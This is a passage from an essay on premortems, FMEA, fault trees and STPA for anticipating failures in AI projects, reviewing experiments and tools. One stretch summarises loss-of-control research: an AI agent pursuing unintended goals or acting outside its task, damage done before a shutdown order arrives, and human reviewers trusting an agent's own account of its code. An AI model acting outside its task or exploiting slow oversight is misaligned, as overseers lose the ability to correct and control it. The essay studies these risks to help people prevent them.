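Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) later ran two small experiments with students. The students read an email from their university's IT department reporting a possible security breach and giving everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. They rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that this plan would succeed. Of 53 students, some then imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, some imagined it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task.

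Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed significantly from the control group's. The researchers call the success version a "promortem", and it is a helpful comparison because it also asks people to treat a future outcome as certain. Treating an outcome as certain evidently doesn't make people doubt a plan unless the outcome is bad.

The other experiment tested whether groups get more from a premortem than individuals do. The researchers expected group discussion to lower confidence further, but they found no significant difference among 43 students, and they took this as a sign that working in a group at least does no harm. The sample is too small to settle that, because an experiment with 43 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. Groups could be moderately better or worse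 than individuals, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

None of this shows that the lower confidence was more accurate. Nobody carried out the flu plan or the password plan, so nobody knows how confident the participants should have been. If a plan has an 80% chance of success and a premortem lowers someone's estimate from 85% to 60%, the estimate becomes much less accurate. People starting a project are more often overconfident than underconfident, so lowering their confidence will usually help. But it may help less when a team's system has just done well in a demanding trial.

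### Blaming bad luck

The largest set of studies is also the least favourable to premortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) tested 2,345 people in three preregistered studies and a small pilot. In the main studies, 937 people predicted the results of the NBA basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams.

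All participants began by making a prediction or setting a goal. Some then imagined that they had failed and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, the comparison groups imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating their prediction.

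The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias and argue that the premortem reduces one bias while making another worse.

They also found that people who had done a premortem were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results. This is at least as worrying as the blame, because lower confidence is supposed to help by making people change something. The hospital's patients are no better off if a project manager starts to doubt the plan but doesn't change it.

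These studies show that people explain imagined failures and successes differently, but not which explanations are further from the truth. An outside cause can be the right explanation. Someone who predicts the basketball playoffs has no influence over them, so an injury to a team's best player can be a perfectly good explanation for a wrong prediction. Blaming circumstances for a missed health goal is harder to excuse. The contrast was sharpest in comparison with people who had imagined success, who may have been taking too much credit.

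The participants also worked alone, on their own predictions and goals, and premortems could work better or worse in a project team. When the hospital's pharmacist writes that doctors do not update the medication list, she is blaming something outside her control, but a doctor on the team can do something about it. When a team has members from every part of the project, fewer causes are outside everyone's control, and reading the lists aloud lets the person who can deal with each cause hear about it. In Klein's procedure, people also list every reason they can think of, so someone who starts with bad luck may go on to list their own mistakes.

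On the other hand, a team can share an excuse. On an AI project, the obvious one is that the company that supplies the model was at fault. Everyone at the hospital could sincerely agree on this, and nobody from the supplier would be there to object. No experiment has yet measured blame in a team premortem, so we don't know which of these effects is stronger.

In the meantime, a facilitator can ask what the team could have done to prepare for each outside cause. "The supplier changed the model without warning" then becomes "we let nurses use a new version before we had tested it", which the hospital can fix.

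Gandhi and colleagues published their work in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022. It does not seem to have led to a journal article or an independent replication. This matters because most of the favourable evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Elizabeth Veinott worked on both the 2010 and the 2020 experiments and supervised Peabody's, and the premortem's inventor co-wrote the 2010 paper. Their results may well be right, but it would be good to see people with no connection to the method repeat them.

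### Fewer failures

The nearest thing to evidence about actual failures comes from army cadets. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 Michigan Tech officer cadets attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Peabody's later account of the field experiment, with 52 cadets, reports the same pattern.

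Every team tried both methods, so the result can't be due to stronger teams having used the premortem. The time is also encouraging, since people often object that they are too busy for this sort of exercise. But the cadets knew which method they were using, and may have tried harder with the new one. Their mistakes were also the kind that a team notices within minutes, whereas the hospital's wrong doses could go unnoticed for months, and by then people may have forgotten what the premortem was about.

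Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) also measured performance in *Tackling upcoming projects*, an experiment on a related exercise. They asked 119 three-person teams to solve a fictional murder by working through 20 puzzles. Some teams first spent five to seven minutes on an "event preview", discussing the result they wanted, what could help or hinder them, and what they would do about it. These teams solved 9.20 puzzles on average, against 8.03 for teams that went straight to work.

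An event preview differs from a premortem in that it concentrates on success and the team talks from the start instead of writing alone. The comparison teams had no discussion at all, so a few minutes of any discussion might have helped as much. The researchers also excluded three teams whose notes showed too little sign of a proper preview, which may have removed some careless teams from the preview group only. The experiment does show that testing such an exercise on real performance is neither difficult nor expensive, and someone could run it again with a premortem group.

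Testing whether premortems prevent failures in real projects would be much harder. Suppose that 20% of projects fail badly, and that holding a premortem reduces this to 15%. That would be well worth an hour's work. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 projects that held a premortem and 900 that did not, and would have to wait for all of them to succeed or fail. For rarer failures, such as an AI system seriously injuring someone, they would need far more projects. The lack of such a study is better explained by this difficulty than by any weakness in premortems.

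### Experiments on AI projects

None of these experiments used an AI project. Bettin and colleagues were designing software, which is closer, but they had no comparison group. Some researchers have given premortem instructions to language models, as in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), but that does not test how the exercise affects people.

A survey experiment on generative AI comes closer. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used 24 scenarios about an invented AI tool, two for each of 12 failure modes. Some participants read only how someone was using the tool, and had to describe something that could "go wrong". Others also read about the failure. The first group answered the ordinary question that Klein designed the premortem to replace. Adding a group who learn that the tool has already failed, but not how, would directly test whether assuming failure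 helps people anticipate problems with AI.

To test teams, researchers could borrow the torpedo design. They would choose an AI system that failed after launch and give teams the plan as it stood before launch. Judges who don't know which method each team used would then compare the team's reasons with the causes that investigators later found. The case would have to be one that participants had never heard of, and members of some teams would have to write alone without being told that the project had failed. The researchers could also record how many of each team's reasons were within its control and whether the team changed the plan.

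## What do engineering hazard analyses find that a story misses?

The premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site missed risks that staff later found by going through each project's activities one by one. A failure story is likely to miss such risks because it follows one sequence of events. The hospital's story goes from an out-of-date medication list to a broken hip, and it leaves out anything outside that sequence, such as the ward's printer.

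Engineers have methods for searching a whole system for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the system part by part and lists how each part could fail. To draw a fault tree, engineers start from a harm and work backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces both methods to military technology of the 1940s and the Apollo programme. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a much newer method, a team goes through the system decision by decision and asks when each decision would be dangerous.

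### Listing how each part can fail

An FMEA team maps the process, takes each step in turn and writes a row for every way that step can go wrong. Here are two rows for the hospital's plan, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts instructions | Draft gives the old, higher dose | Medication list is out of date | Patient faints and breaks a hip | Nurse reads draft | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
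| Model drafts instructions | Draft leaves out an appointment | Clinic booked it after the model had read the record | Patient has a check-up some weeks late | Nurse reads draft | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |

The team scores severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, so a detectability of 10 means people would almost never notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, or RPN. It then chooses actions, starting with the failures with the highest RPNs, and names someone to carry them out.

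Much of the benefit of an FMEA comes from having to fill in rows for dull steps. In the hospital's plan, a nurse prints the approved instructions and hands them to the patient. None of the six reasons on the premortem's board concerned that step. An FMEA team has to write down how it could fail, and might notice that two patients' pages can come out of the printer together.

The RPN is much harder to defend. In the table, it ranks a broken hip below a late check-up. The scores are only ranks, so a 9 is worse than a 5, but not by any defined amount. Suppose that on the hospital's scale, an occurrence score of 4 means one draft in 400 and an 8 means one in 20. Missing appointments are then 20 times as common as old doses, but the RPN treats them as twice as common. It also treats a broken hip as 1.8 times as bad as a late check-up, which few patients would accept. The right order depends on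 how many late check-ups are as bad as one broken hip, which the team can avoid deciding by multiplying the ranks. If the answer is more than 20, the old dose should come first.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) also note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and that 24 combinations of scores produce an RPN of 120. These include a rare catastrophe (10 × 2 × 6) and a constant nuisance (2 × 10 × 6). Small changes of opinion can also affect the ranking. If one persuasive doctor raised the severity of the old dose from 9 to 10, its RPN would rise to 280, the same as that of the missing appointment.

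*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether detectability belongs in the product, since being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Hospitals still use the RPN. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, relies on RPNs although it says the RPN is "not reliably suited for prioritization". According to VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023), the handbook shared by the German and American car industries replaces the RPN with an "action priority". PTC, a software company, explains that this gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and last to detection. The hospital could similarly sort its table by severity before looking at the other scores.

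A table that looks complete can also leave out common failures. Shebl and colleagues had two teams, with 14 staff between them, analyse how two English teaching hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored a pair of intravenous antibiotics. They compared the teams' tables with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had listed the kind of failure involved in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of. The teams also expected most failures to happen far more often than the reports suggested, but they may not have been wrong, because staff don't report every incident.

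FMEA takes longer than a premortem, though perhaps not as long as people fear. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on eight processes in a Finnish children's hospital, including the introduction of an app for patients. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours on each process. They found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. Staff had proposed another 11 processes, but seven dropped out because people couldn't find the time. The researchers note that studies of FMEA usually recommend actions and seldom report fewer failures afterwards, so its record of reducing failures is not obviously better than the premortem's.

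### Working backwards from the harm

A fault tree has one harm at the top and branches down to the events that could cause it. Where a branch needs all of the events below it, engineers draw an AND gate. Where any one of them is enough, they draw an OR gate. A small tree for the hospital looks like this:

- A wrong dose reaches a patient if both of these happen (AND):
  - The draft contains a wrong dose, because either of these happens (OR):
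    - The medication list is out of date (probability 0.0025)
    - The model miscopies a correct list (0.0025)
  - The nurse misses the error (0.1)

For an OR gate with rare events, engineers can add the probabilities, which gives a 0.005 chance of a wrong draft. For an AND gate, they multiply the probabilities if the events are independent. That gives 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per discharge, or 73 wrong instructions a year, the same as in the hospital's earlier table.

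The tree shows that both routes to the harm pass through the nurse. The hospital's failure story also included the nurse, but it followed only one route, so it could not show that she was the last defence on both.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, propose using fault trees together with FMEA when a clinic introduces machine learning. Staff map the whole workflow, use FMEA to work forwards from failures in single steps, and use a fault tree to work backwards from a bad result. They then focus their checks on the largest risks and repeat the analysis until the remaining risk is acceptable. Mercolli and colleagues borrow this procedure from radiotherapy, where faulty outcomes often come from how people organise the work rather than from broken equipment. They illustrate it with a generic imaging workflow,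 so their paper does not show how well it would work in a busy clinic.

The weak point of the hospital's calculation is the word "independent". Multiplying by 0.1 assumes that the nurse is equally likely to miss an error whatever caused it. But errors that come from the list are harder for her to spot, because her screen shows the same wrong dose. Suppose she misses 10% of the model's copying errors but 60% of the errors that come from the list. The chance of a wrong dose reaching a patient is then:

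0.0025 × 0.1 + 0.0025 × 0.6 = 0.00175

That is 3.5 times the original figure, or about 256 patients a year instead of 73.

Dependence also makes extra safeguards look better than they are. In a calculation that assumes independence, adding a second nurse who also misses one error in ten would cut the 73 wrong instructions to about seven. But if she looks at the same screen as her colleague, she may miss every list error that her colleague missed, and about 223 wrong instructions would still get through. A second AI model might be no better. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI agents running on the same model tended to fail together. They warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate parts without evidence that the parts fail independently.

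Fault trees also need numbers, or at least a list of events to put in the boxes. In its standard form, quantitative risk analysis adds up frequency times consequence over every possible bad event:

total risk per year = Σ (frequency of event per year × consequence of event)

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this is impractical for systems that use large language models, because nobody can list all the events and attackers adapt to the defences. The hospital can count wrong doses, but a company worried about losing control of a powerful AI system has no past catastrophes to count, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Their other reason for setting fault trees aside is that a tree needs an identifiable event to start the trouble, and people might lose control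 gradually without one.

### Looking for unsafe decisions

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems often happen because nobody keeps the system within safe limits, even when no part has broken. She and John Thomas later turned this theory into a method called STPA.

In STPA, a controller is a person, organisation or machine that directs something else through control actions, such as orders, approvals or settings. The controller receives feedback on what is happening. It also has a picture of what it is directing, and this picture can be wrong.

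The analysis has four steps. The hospital's team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury to a patient, and the hazard is a patient going home with instructions that do not match the current prescription. The team also sets the system's boundary at the hospital's front door, because the hospital has little control beyond it.

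Next, the team draws the control structure. Managers, at the top, decide how many drafts each nurse must read. Nurses approve or correct the drafts. Feedback travels the other way. Managers see the edit rate, and nurses see the medication list on their screens. The drawing alone can expose a problem. If no arrow runs from patients back to the hospital, nobody there will learn that the instructions were wrong until a patient returns by ambulance.

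In the third step, the team takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four possibilities: not providing the action, providing it, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or applying it too long. For the nurse's approval, the results might be:

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
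| Not given | The nurse is called to an emergency, and the patient leaves with no written instructions |
| Given | The nurse approves a draft with the wrong dose |
| Given at the wrong time | The nurse approves the draft before the doctor's final visit, or after the patient has left |
| Lasts too long or too short | The approval still stands after the doctor changes the dose, or it lapses at midnight and the ward can't print the instructions for a patient leaving at one |

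The hospital's premortem covered only one of these rows, the one in which the nurse approves a wrong dose. The two antibiotic teams needed a prompt like the "not given" row, because anyone who applied it to "give the patient the drug" would have had to consider an omitted dose.

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the nurse may have an outdated understanding of the patient's treatment, or she may learn of a change late. The team then writes requirements to prevent the unsafe actions. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, counts writing these requirements as a fifth step.

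The row about approvals that last too long leads to an accident in which every part works as designed. Suppose the hospital has built its block against out-of-date lists. At nine, the list correctly gives the dose as 10 mg. The model copies it correctly, and the nurse checks the dose against the prescription and approves the draft. At eleven, the doctor finds that the patient's blood pressure is low and rightly halves the dose. The list updates at once. At noon, the printer prints the instructions the nurse approved, and the patient goes home with the old dose.

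The pharmacist may notice later that the dose changed, but neither the block nor the nurse's careful check has prevented the error. An FMEA team could have found it by listing "approval goes out of date" as a failure mode, but it would have been easy to overlook because people filling in a "failure mode" column tend to look for something that has failed. An AI system can also create a hazard while behaving exactly as its developers trained it to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the ability to find harm without a faulty part as one of STPA's main attractions for AI.

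Once someone has seen the problem, the remedy is simple. Any change to a prescription should cancel the approval. Cancelling is itself a control action, so the team asks the same four questions about it. The cancellation could come too late, for example when the patient is already in the car park with the printed page, so the ward also needs a way to contact patients who have just left.

### Applying the methods to AI

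Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three different AI systems. One was a statistical model from the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Another, in Canada, learns how much insulin a diabetic patient needs and delivers it without human approval. The third case was AI image generators, which artists use to make storyboards. Rismani did all three analyses, with a different amount of information for each. The sepsis analysis relied on a published paper and a meeting with a developer. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, the team interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

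The sepsis case shows most clearly what a test of the model would miss. An audit could find the alarm accurate enough, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted it too much or misunderstood it. The researchers also found that an AI system's role can change without any change to its software. The alarm advises doctors as long as they are free to ignore it, but if a hospital requires them to act on it, it is in effect directing them. The discharge assistant's role could change in the same way. If managers allow a nurse five seconds per draft, her approval is a formality and the model determines what patients read.

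The researchers found that STPA's four steps worked for AI with some changes, which they published as a guideline called PHASE. Its users consider harms such as loss of privacy and creativity, as well as injury. They also look for cases where retraining or wider use has changed what a system does, so that its safeguards no longer fit. The researchers tried the guideline with students in a graduate course and revised it. The guideline also describes an earlier comparison on image generators, in which STPA was more structured than FMEA and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company organises its work.

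These results are encouraging, but the same people adapted the method, applied it and judged the outcome. They acknowledge that different analysts could leave out different things, and suggest having several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. The method also takes expertise. An ordinary project team might find much less in an afternoon than Rismani did over several months.

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to organise the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They took the simplest possible arrangement, a human controlling a process that contains an AI. For each part of this arrangement, they asked which features of AI could make control inadequate, and they collected the answers in a table of prompts for other analysts. Some causes are technical, such as an AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others are social, such as an organisation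 that comes to depend on a system too valuable to switch off.

They expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially troublesome, because an AI system can work much faster than the person supervising it. A human decision that would be quick enough in a factory may come too late with an AI system. They tried the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They had no outside participants and did not compare STPA with other methods, though they cite earlier work by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that less structured analysis may miss. Their simple setup also leaves out groups of AI agents, people who deliberately undermine control, and the managers and regulators above the human controller.

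Carlucci and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which an AI company lets its own AI agent write and change the company's code. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they modeled a generic company from published safety policies, reports and laws, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted access. In one failure identified by their STPA, the company's safety staff correctly decide to shut the agent down, but the order comes after it has done damage. This can happen even if the monitoring works, because the signal reaches the staff late or the approval procedure takes too long.

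One study combined STPA with two related methods. One of these methods, which checks an organisation's plans for missing responsibilities, revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in what AI companies publish. In one case, a named authority could expand the use of a model, but no counterpart could restrict it. The companies may have filled these gaps internally without saying so.

The other method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is used to find harm that comes from ordinary variation in people's work. Staff might grant a few more exceptions, drop alerts that never seem to find anything, and keep the same review rules as the amount of code grows. Each choice is sensible in isolation, but they all respond to the same pressure to get more done, so several safeguards can weaken together without anything breaking. An engineer who multiplied the safeguards' original failure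 rates in a fault tree would badly underestimate the risk.

FRAM also suggested why human review may be less independent than it looks. The reviewer receives the agent's code along with the agent's explanation of it, and may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code afresh. Carlucci and colleagues stress that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this. The hospital's rule that a nurse must type each changed dose from the prescription helps here because it makes her consult something other than the draft.

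None of this shows that such problems are happening at a real company. The researchers say only developers have the records needed to find out, and they decline to rank the hazards for the same reason. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. They discarded two FRAM findings, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it described ordinary software maintenance.

Pan and colleagues adapted FMEA, the older method, to AI. Their table has 12 failure modes at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. For each failure mode, the table gives typical causes, signs and controls. For "unsafe actions", for instance, it lists excessive permissions as a possible cause, attempts to act outside the task as a sign, and an independent check before the agent acts as a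 control. The table has no severity, occurrence or detectability scores, so it avoids the problems with the RPN, but users must set their own priorities.

FMEA is commonly criticized for examining parts separately and missing how they interact. The four levels help with this. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. But theirs is a perspective paper with no participants, and its case studies apply statistics to records such as driverless-car tests. They do not test whether a project team with this table would find more failures than a team without it.

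### What a story adds

A team with an hour can hold a premortem but probably can't complete an STPA. The difference in time matters less as language models begin to draft parts of these analyses, as they did in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026). Stories would still be worth writing even if the engineering methods took no time, because stories are better at describing what people want and fear.

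Rismani and colleagues say that STPA's language of control and feedback doesn't capture collaborative decisions and social influence well. A diagram can show that the project manager reports to the hospital's board, but it has no natural place for his promise to the board of a launch date or the embarrassment he would feel if he missed it. STPA doesn't exclude such pressures, and the researchers' own analysis includes a safety analyst with too little time to review the data before a launch. But someone has to think of these pressures first, and people working on the project often know about them already.

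A story can also go beyond the boundary that keeps an analysis manageable. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the AI company and left harm to the rest of society for a separate analysis. The hospital's analysis stopped at the front door. A nurse writing a failure story can follow the patient home, where her family doctor's records still show 10 mg, a pharmacy delivers the old tablets automatically, and her daughter puts them in the pillbox. The hospital can't control any of those people, but it could phone the family doctor.

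Stories can also show how often an error listed in a table is likely to happen. "Approves the draft before the doctor's final visit" looks like an occasional slip. Now suppose it is January and the hospital is short of beds. Managers tell every ward to send patients home before noon, and each Friday they publish a ranking of the wards. To keep their ward off the bottom, the nurses start approving drafts at eight every morning, before the doctors come round. Reminding them to wait would work for only about a week, so the hospital would have to change the target.

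## Can past incidents and AI models suggest failures people overlook?

Failure stories and hazard analyses both depend on a participant thinking of the failure. Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest that developers often miss harms because of "failures of imagination", science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's term for forecasts that accept a new technology but picture the resulting future too simply. Some of the conference papers they read counted only benefits to companies and governments, or looked for harm only in war and mass disaster. That leaves out people who never use the system but can be affected by it, such as an academic whom students rate online. Checklists are a common remedy, but Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that a general list can narrow people's idea of what could go wrong.

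They offer this diagnosis as a conjecture. A simpler explanation is that nobody asks developers to imagine harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, interviewed ten Google employees who build things by writing prompts for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while doing this work, but none of the other six did. One engineer avoided compliance tools "unless I have to". If the main problem is that nobody asks, almost any exercise that makes people stop and think should help. If the problem is imagination, people also need material to work with. Researchers have tried giving them real incidents and suggestions from a language model.

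### Showing people incidents and possible harms

Farsight, a plug-in for prompt-writing software, uses both past incidents and a language model. It compares a user's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and displays a warning symbol that becomes more conspicuous as the number of similar reports increases. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar that shows the headlines next to uses and harms proposed by the language model. From there, the user can open a tree in which the model lists the application's possible uses, the people each use affects, and the harms those people might suffer. Users can edit or delete any branch and add their own.

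Farsight suggested that a human resources department might use a toxic comment detector to screen job applicants. Few participants had expected this use. One participant quickly saw that the detector might wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups and so undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. The participants first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summarizer could cause. They then examined the toxicity detector with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version without the tree, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harms with a long list of harm types. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summarizer, again unaided.

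People who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on average the second time, and those who had used the lighter version named 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. The guide group had also just spent up to 25 minutes thinking about harms, so that alone does not explain the other groups' gains. But the researchers suspect that the guide tired some people out, which would make Farsight look better by comparison.

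Seven raters, who did not know which aid each person had used, scored the likelihood and severity of the harms. The average scores did not change significantly, so people seem to have found more harms of about the same quality. But the study could easily have missed a real change in quality, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As in the 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight, the lists got longer, but we don't know whether they improved.

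At first, most people began their search with a technical failure, such as an inaccurate summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them began by asking who would use the tool and for what. Those who had used Farsight were also more likely to consider harms to people who don't use the tool, and harms that occur even when it works correctly, such as students using it to cheat.

The study can't show whether the incidents or the model's suggestions produced the benefit, because each version of Farsight displayed both. Participants rated the incidents less useful than the other features. Some said the articles had little to do with their prompt or took too long to read. Even in the researchers' own example, a fictional teacher building a tool to comment on essays gets articles mostly about students cheating.

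### Finding the right incident

Farsight ran on PaLM 2, a model that is now long out of date, but a better model would not have fixed its search. Two texts can be about the same subject and describe failures that have nothing to do with each other. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to match the circumstances as well as the words. Their system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new software. A language model, GPT-4o, labels every incident and product with eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the scale of operation. RiskLens then scores each incident for a given product:

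relevance = σ(weights of the matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + constant)

The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Sharing a technology adds 1.178 to the total and sharing a field adds 1.058, but sharing a way of interacting, such as voice or text, adds only 0.489. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a model writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the user's product, and suggests what to do about it.

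One product in the tests was a digital wallet that stores receipts. A search by text similarity alone returned a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train its image generator. RiskLens returned an incident in which users of the chatbot company Character AI could see other people's private conversations, which is a much better warning for a company that stores people's financial records.

To compare the two searches more broadly, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which incident was more relevant to a product. It chose the one from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). It also did so in 128 of 150 comparisons (85%) on products from the following twenty months, although the market had changed a lot by then, with the share of products that GPT-4o labelled as autonomous agents rising from 1% to 18%.

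These figures overstate RiskLens's performance because the system learned its weights from 50,000 relevance ratings by GPT-4o, so it should do well when GPT-4o is also the judge. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance, but judges who had not built the system would be better.

GPT-4o also gave higher ratings to incidents from the same field of use, so RiskLens partly learned to rank those incidents higher. The hospital with the discharge assistant could therefore miss relevant incidents from other fields. Suppose a warehouse robot kept sending out the wrong parts because it was working from yesterday's stock list. The robot and the assistant have little in common, but an out-of-date list caused both failures.

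Tang and colleagues also watched 21 people use the system, mainly graduate students and researchers who knew AI well. Each diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the incidents, and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that the first attempt had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents made it possible to justify a rating. But the study had no comparison group, nobody else rated the plans, and people who have just spent an hour improving a plan will probably think it has improved. The participants became more confident in their way of assessing risks, which a team could easily mistake for confidence in the product.

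The participants' objections may be the most useful result. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent is of little use to a company that already obtains consent. Another found that a generated scenario had strayed from the incident it was supposed to draw on. The researchers responded by adding 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the country's laws. The new version won 91% of its comparisons, up from 86%, but the judge was now applying criteria from the same interviews, so the increase doesn't show that the search improved.

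A team can apply this idea without software. For each past incident, the team asks what allowed the failure, whether its own project shares those conditions, and what would prevent the failure there. Deciding that an incident does not apply can also be useful, because the team has to name the safeguard that would prevent the failure in its project, and can then check that it works.

### Getting more out of each incident

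A team can also ask how an incident could have been worse, which psychologists call a downward counterfactual. For example, a hospital could imagine the Character AI leak happening to its own assistant, with nobody reporting it for a month and people able to change one another's records as well as read them. A patient could then go home with a dose that a stranger had typed in. Each change to the original incident is small, but together they give the hospital a failure it would not find by searching for past cases. The question is especially useful after a near miss, which people can easily take as proof that their safeguards work.

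Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, looked for what many incidents have in common. They analysed 774 uses of AI, excluding deliberate misuse. Of these, 261 had caused harm, and the rest were mostly ordinary industrial applications. Many of the harmful systems needed to perform better than anyone could realistically have expected. For instance, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because people can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript.

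Their method helps a team look for such a mismatch before it builds anything. The team places its idea on three grids. The first compares the performance the system needs with what the team can expect. The second compares the likely gap in performance between groups of people with how much that gap would matter. The third compares how often the system will make errors with how serious they will be. Four more grids help the team make these judgments. They cover the quality of the data, information the model will not have, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily people can detect and correct errors.

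The hospital's plan does badly on these grids. Doses have to be almost perfect, but the medication lists are often out of date, the current dose is in a different program, and the nurse can't easily spot an error that also appears on her screen. The team could see this without imagining the woman who falls on the stairs. They might then choose an easier task for the model, such as drafting the advice on diet and wound care, and copy the doses directly from the prescribing system. Premortems may rarely lead people to abandon a plan, so it helps to have a way to question the idea itself before anyone has spent money on it.

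Saxena and colleagues also ask whether the AI adds to existing risks. Nurses who write instructions by hand can also copy an old dose, so the hospital should count those errors before launch. Otherwise, it won't know whether the assistant has made things worse.

The method's main weakness is that the team estimates its own system's performance, so an overconfident team will put its idea in a safe square. The researchers tried the grids on six case studies themselves, which shows how the grids work but not how a project team with a deadline would fill them in.

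### Can a model write the premortem?

A language model can write a page of reasons for a project's failure in seconds, so a busy team may be tempted to skip the premortem meeting. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons students and GPT-4 gave for the failure of the same plan. They call this a first step, and a comparison of lists cannot be much more than that, because a model's list that resembles the students' may have the same gaps, and if the list is different, somebody still has to find out which reasons are real.

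Lists also leave out what happens between people. On Klein's air-campaign project, a model given the plan might have predicted that the software would run slowly on old laptops, but it could not have predicted that the developers had built a shortcut and not mentioned it. They brought it up because they heard a colleague describe the problem. At the hospital, no document records that the project manager promised the board a launch date before anyone had checked the medication data. He has to say so, and once he has, it is easier for the nurse to say that she doesn't have time to check forty drafts an hour.

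A model's list also might not lower anyone's confidence. In the 2010 experiment with the flu plan, people wrote their own reasons for the failure, and a reason from a machine is easier to dismiss than one you have just thought of yourself.

AI models are useful for work that requires breadth and patience. Nair and colleagues used them to help with FMEA, and Carlucci and colleagues to suggest scenarios for their hazard analyses. Someone still has to remove the poor suggestions. A team that can't do this may end up with a longer list and less time to deal with the failures that matter.

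A model's suggestions can also help people think of other harms. In the Farsight study, the model's suggestions included online moderators using the toxicity detector and, separately, hate groups using it to find recruits. A participant combined the two and realized that moderators could receive death threats from people who felt censored. But Wang and colleagues noticed that people shown generated harms often began by reviewing them, working out why the model had generated each one and whether it was plausible. A team that starts its premortem with a model's list will probably spend much of the session reviewing it.

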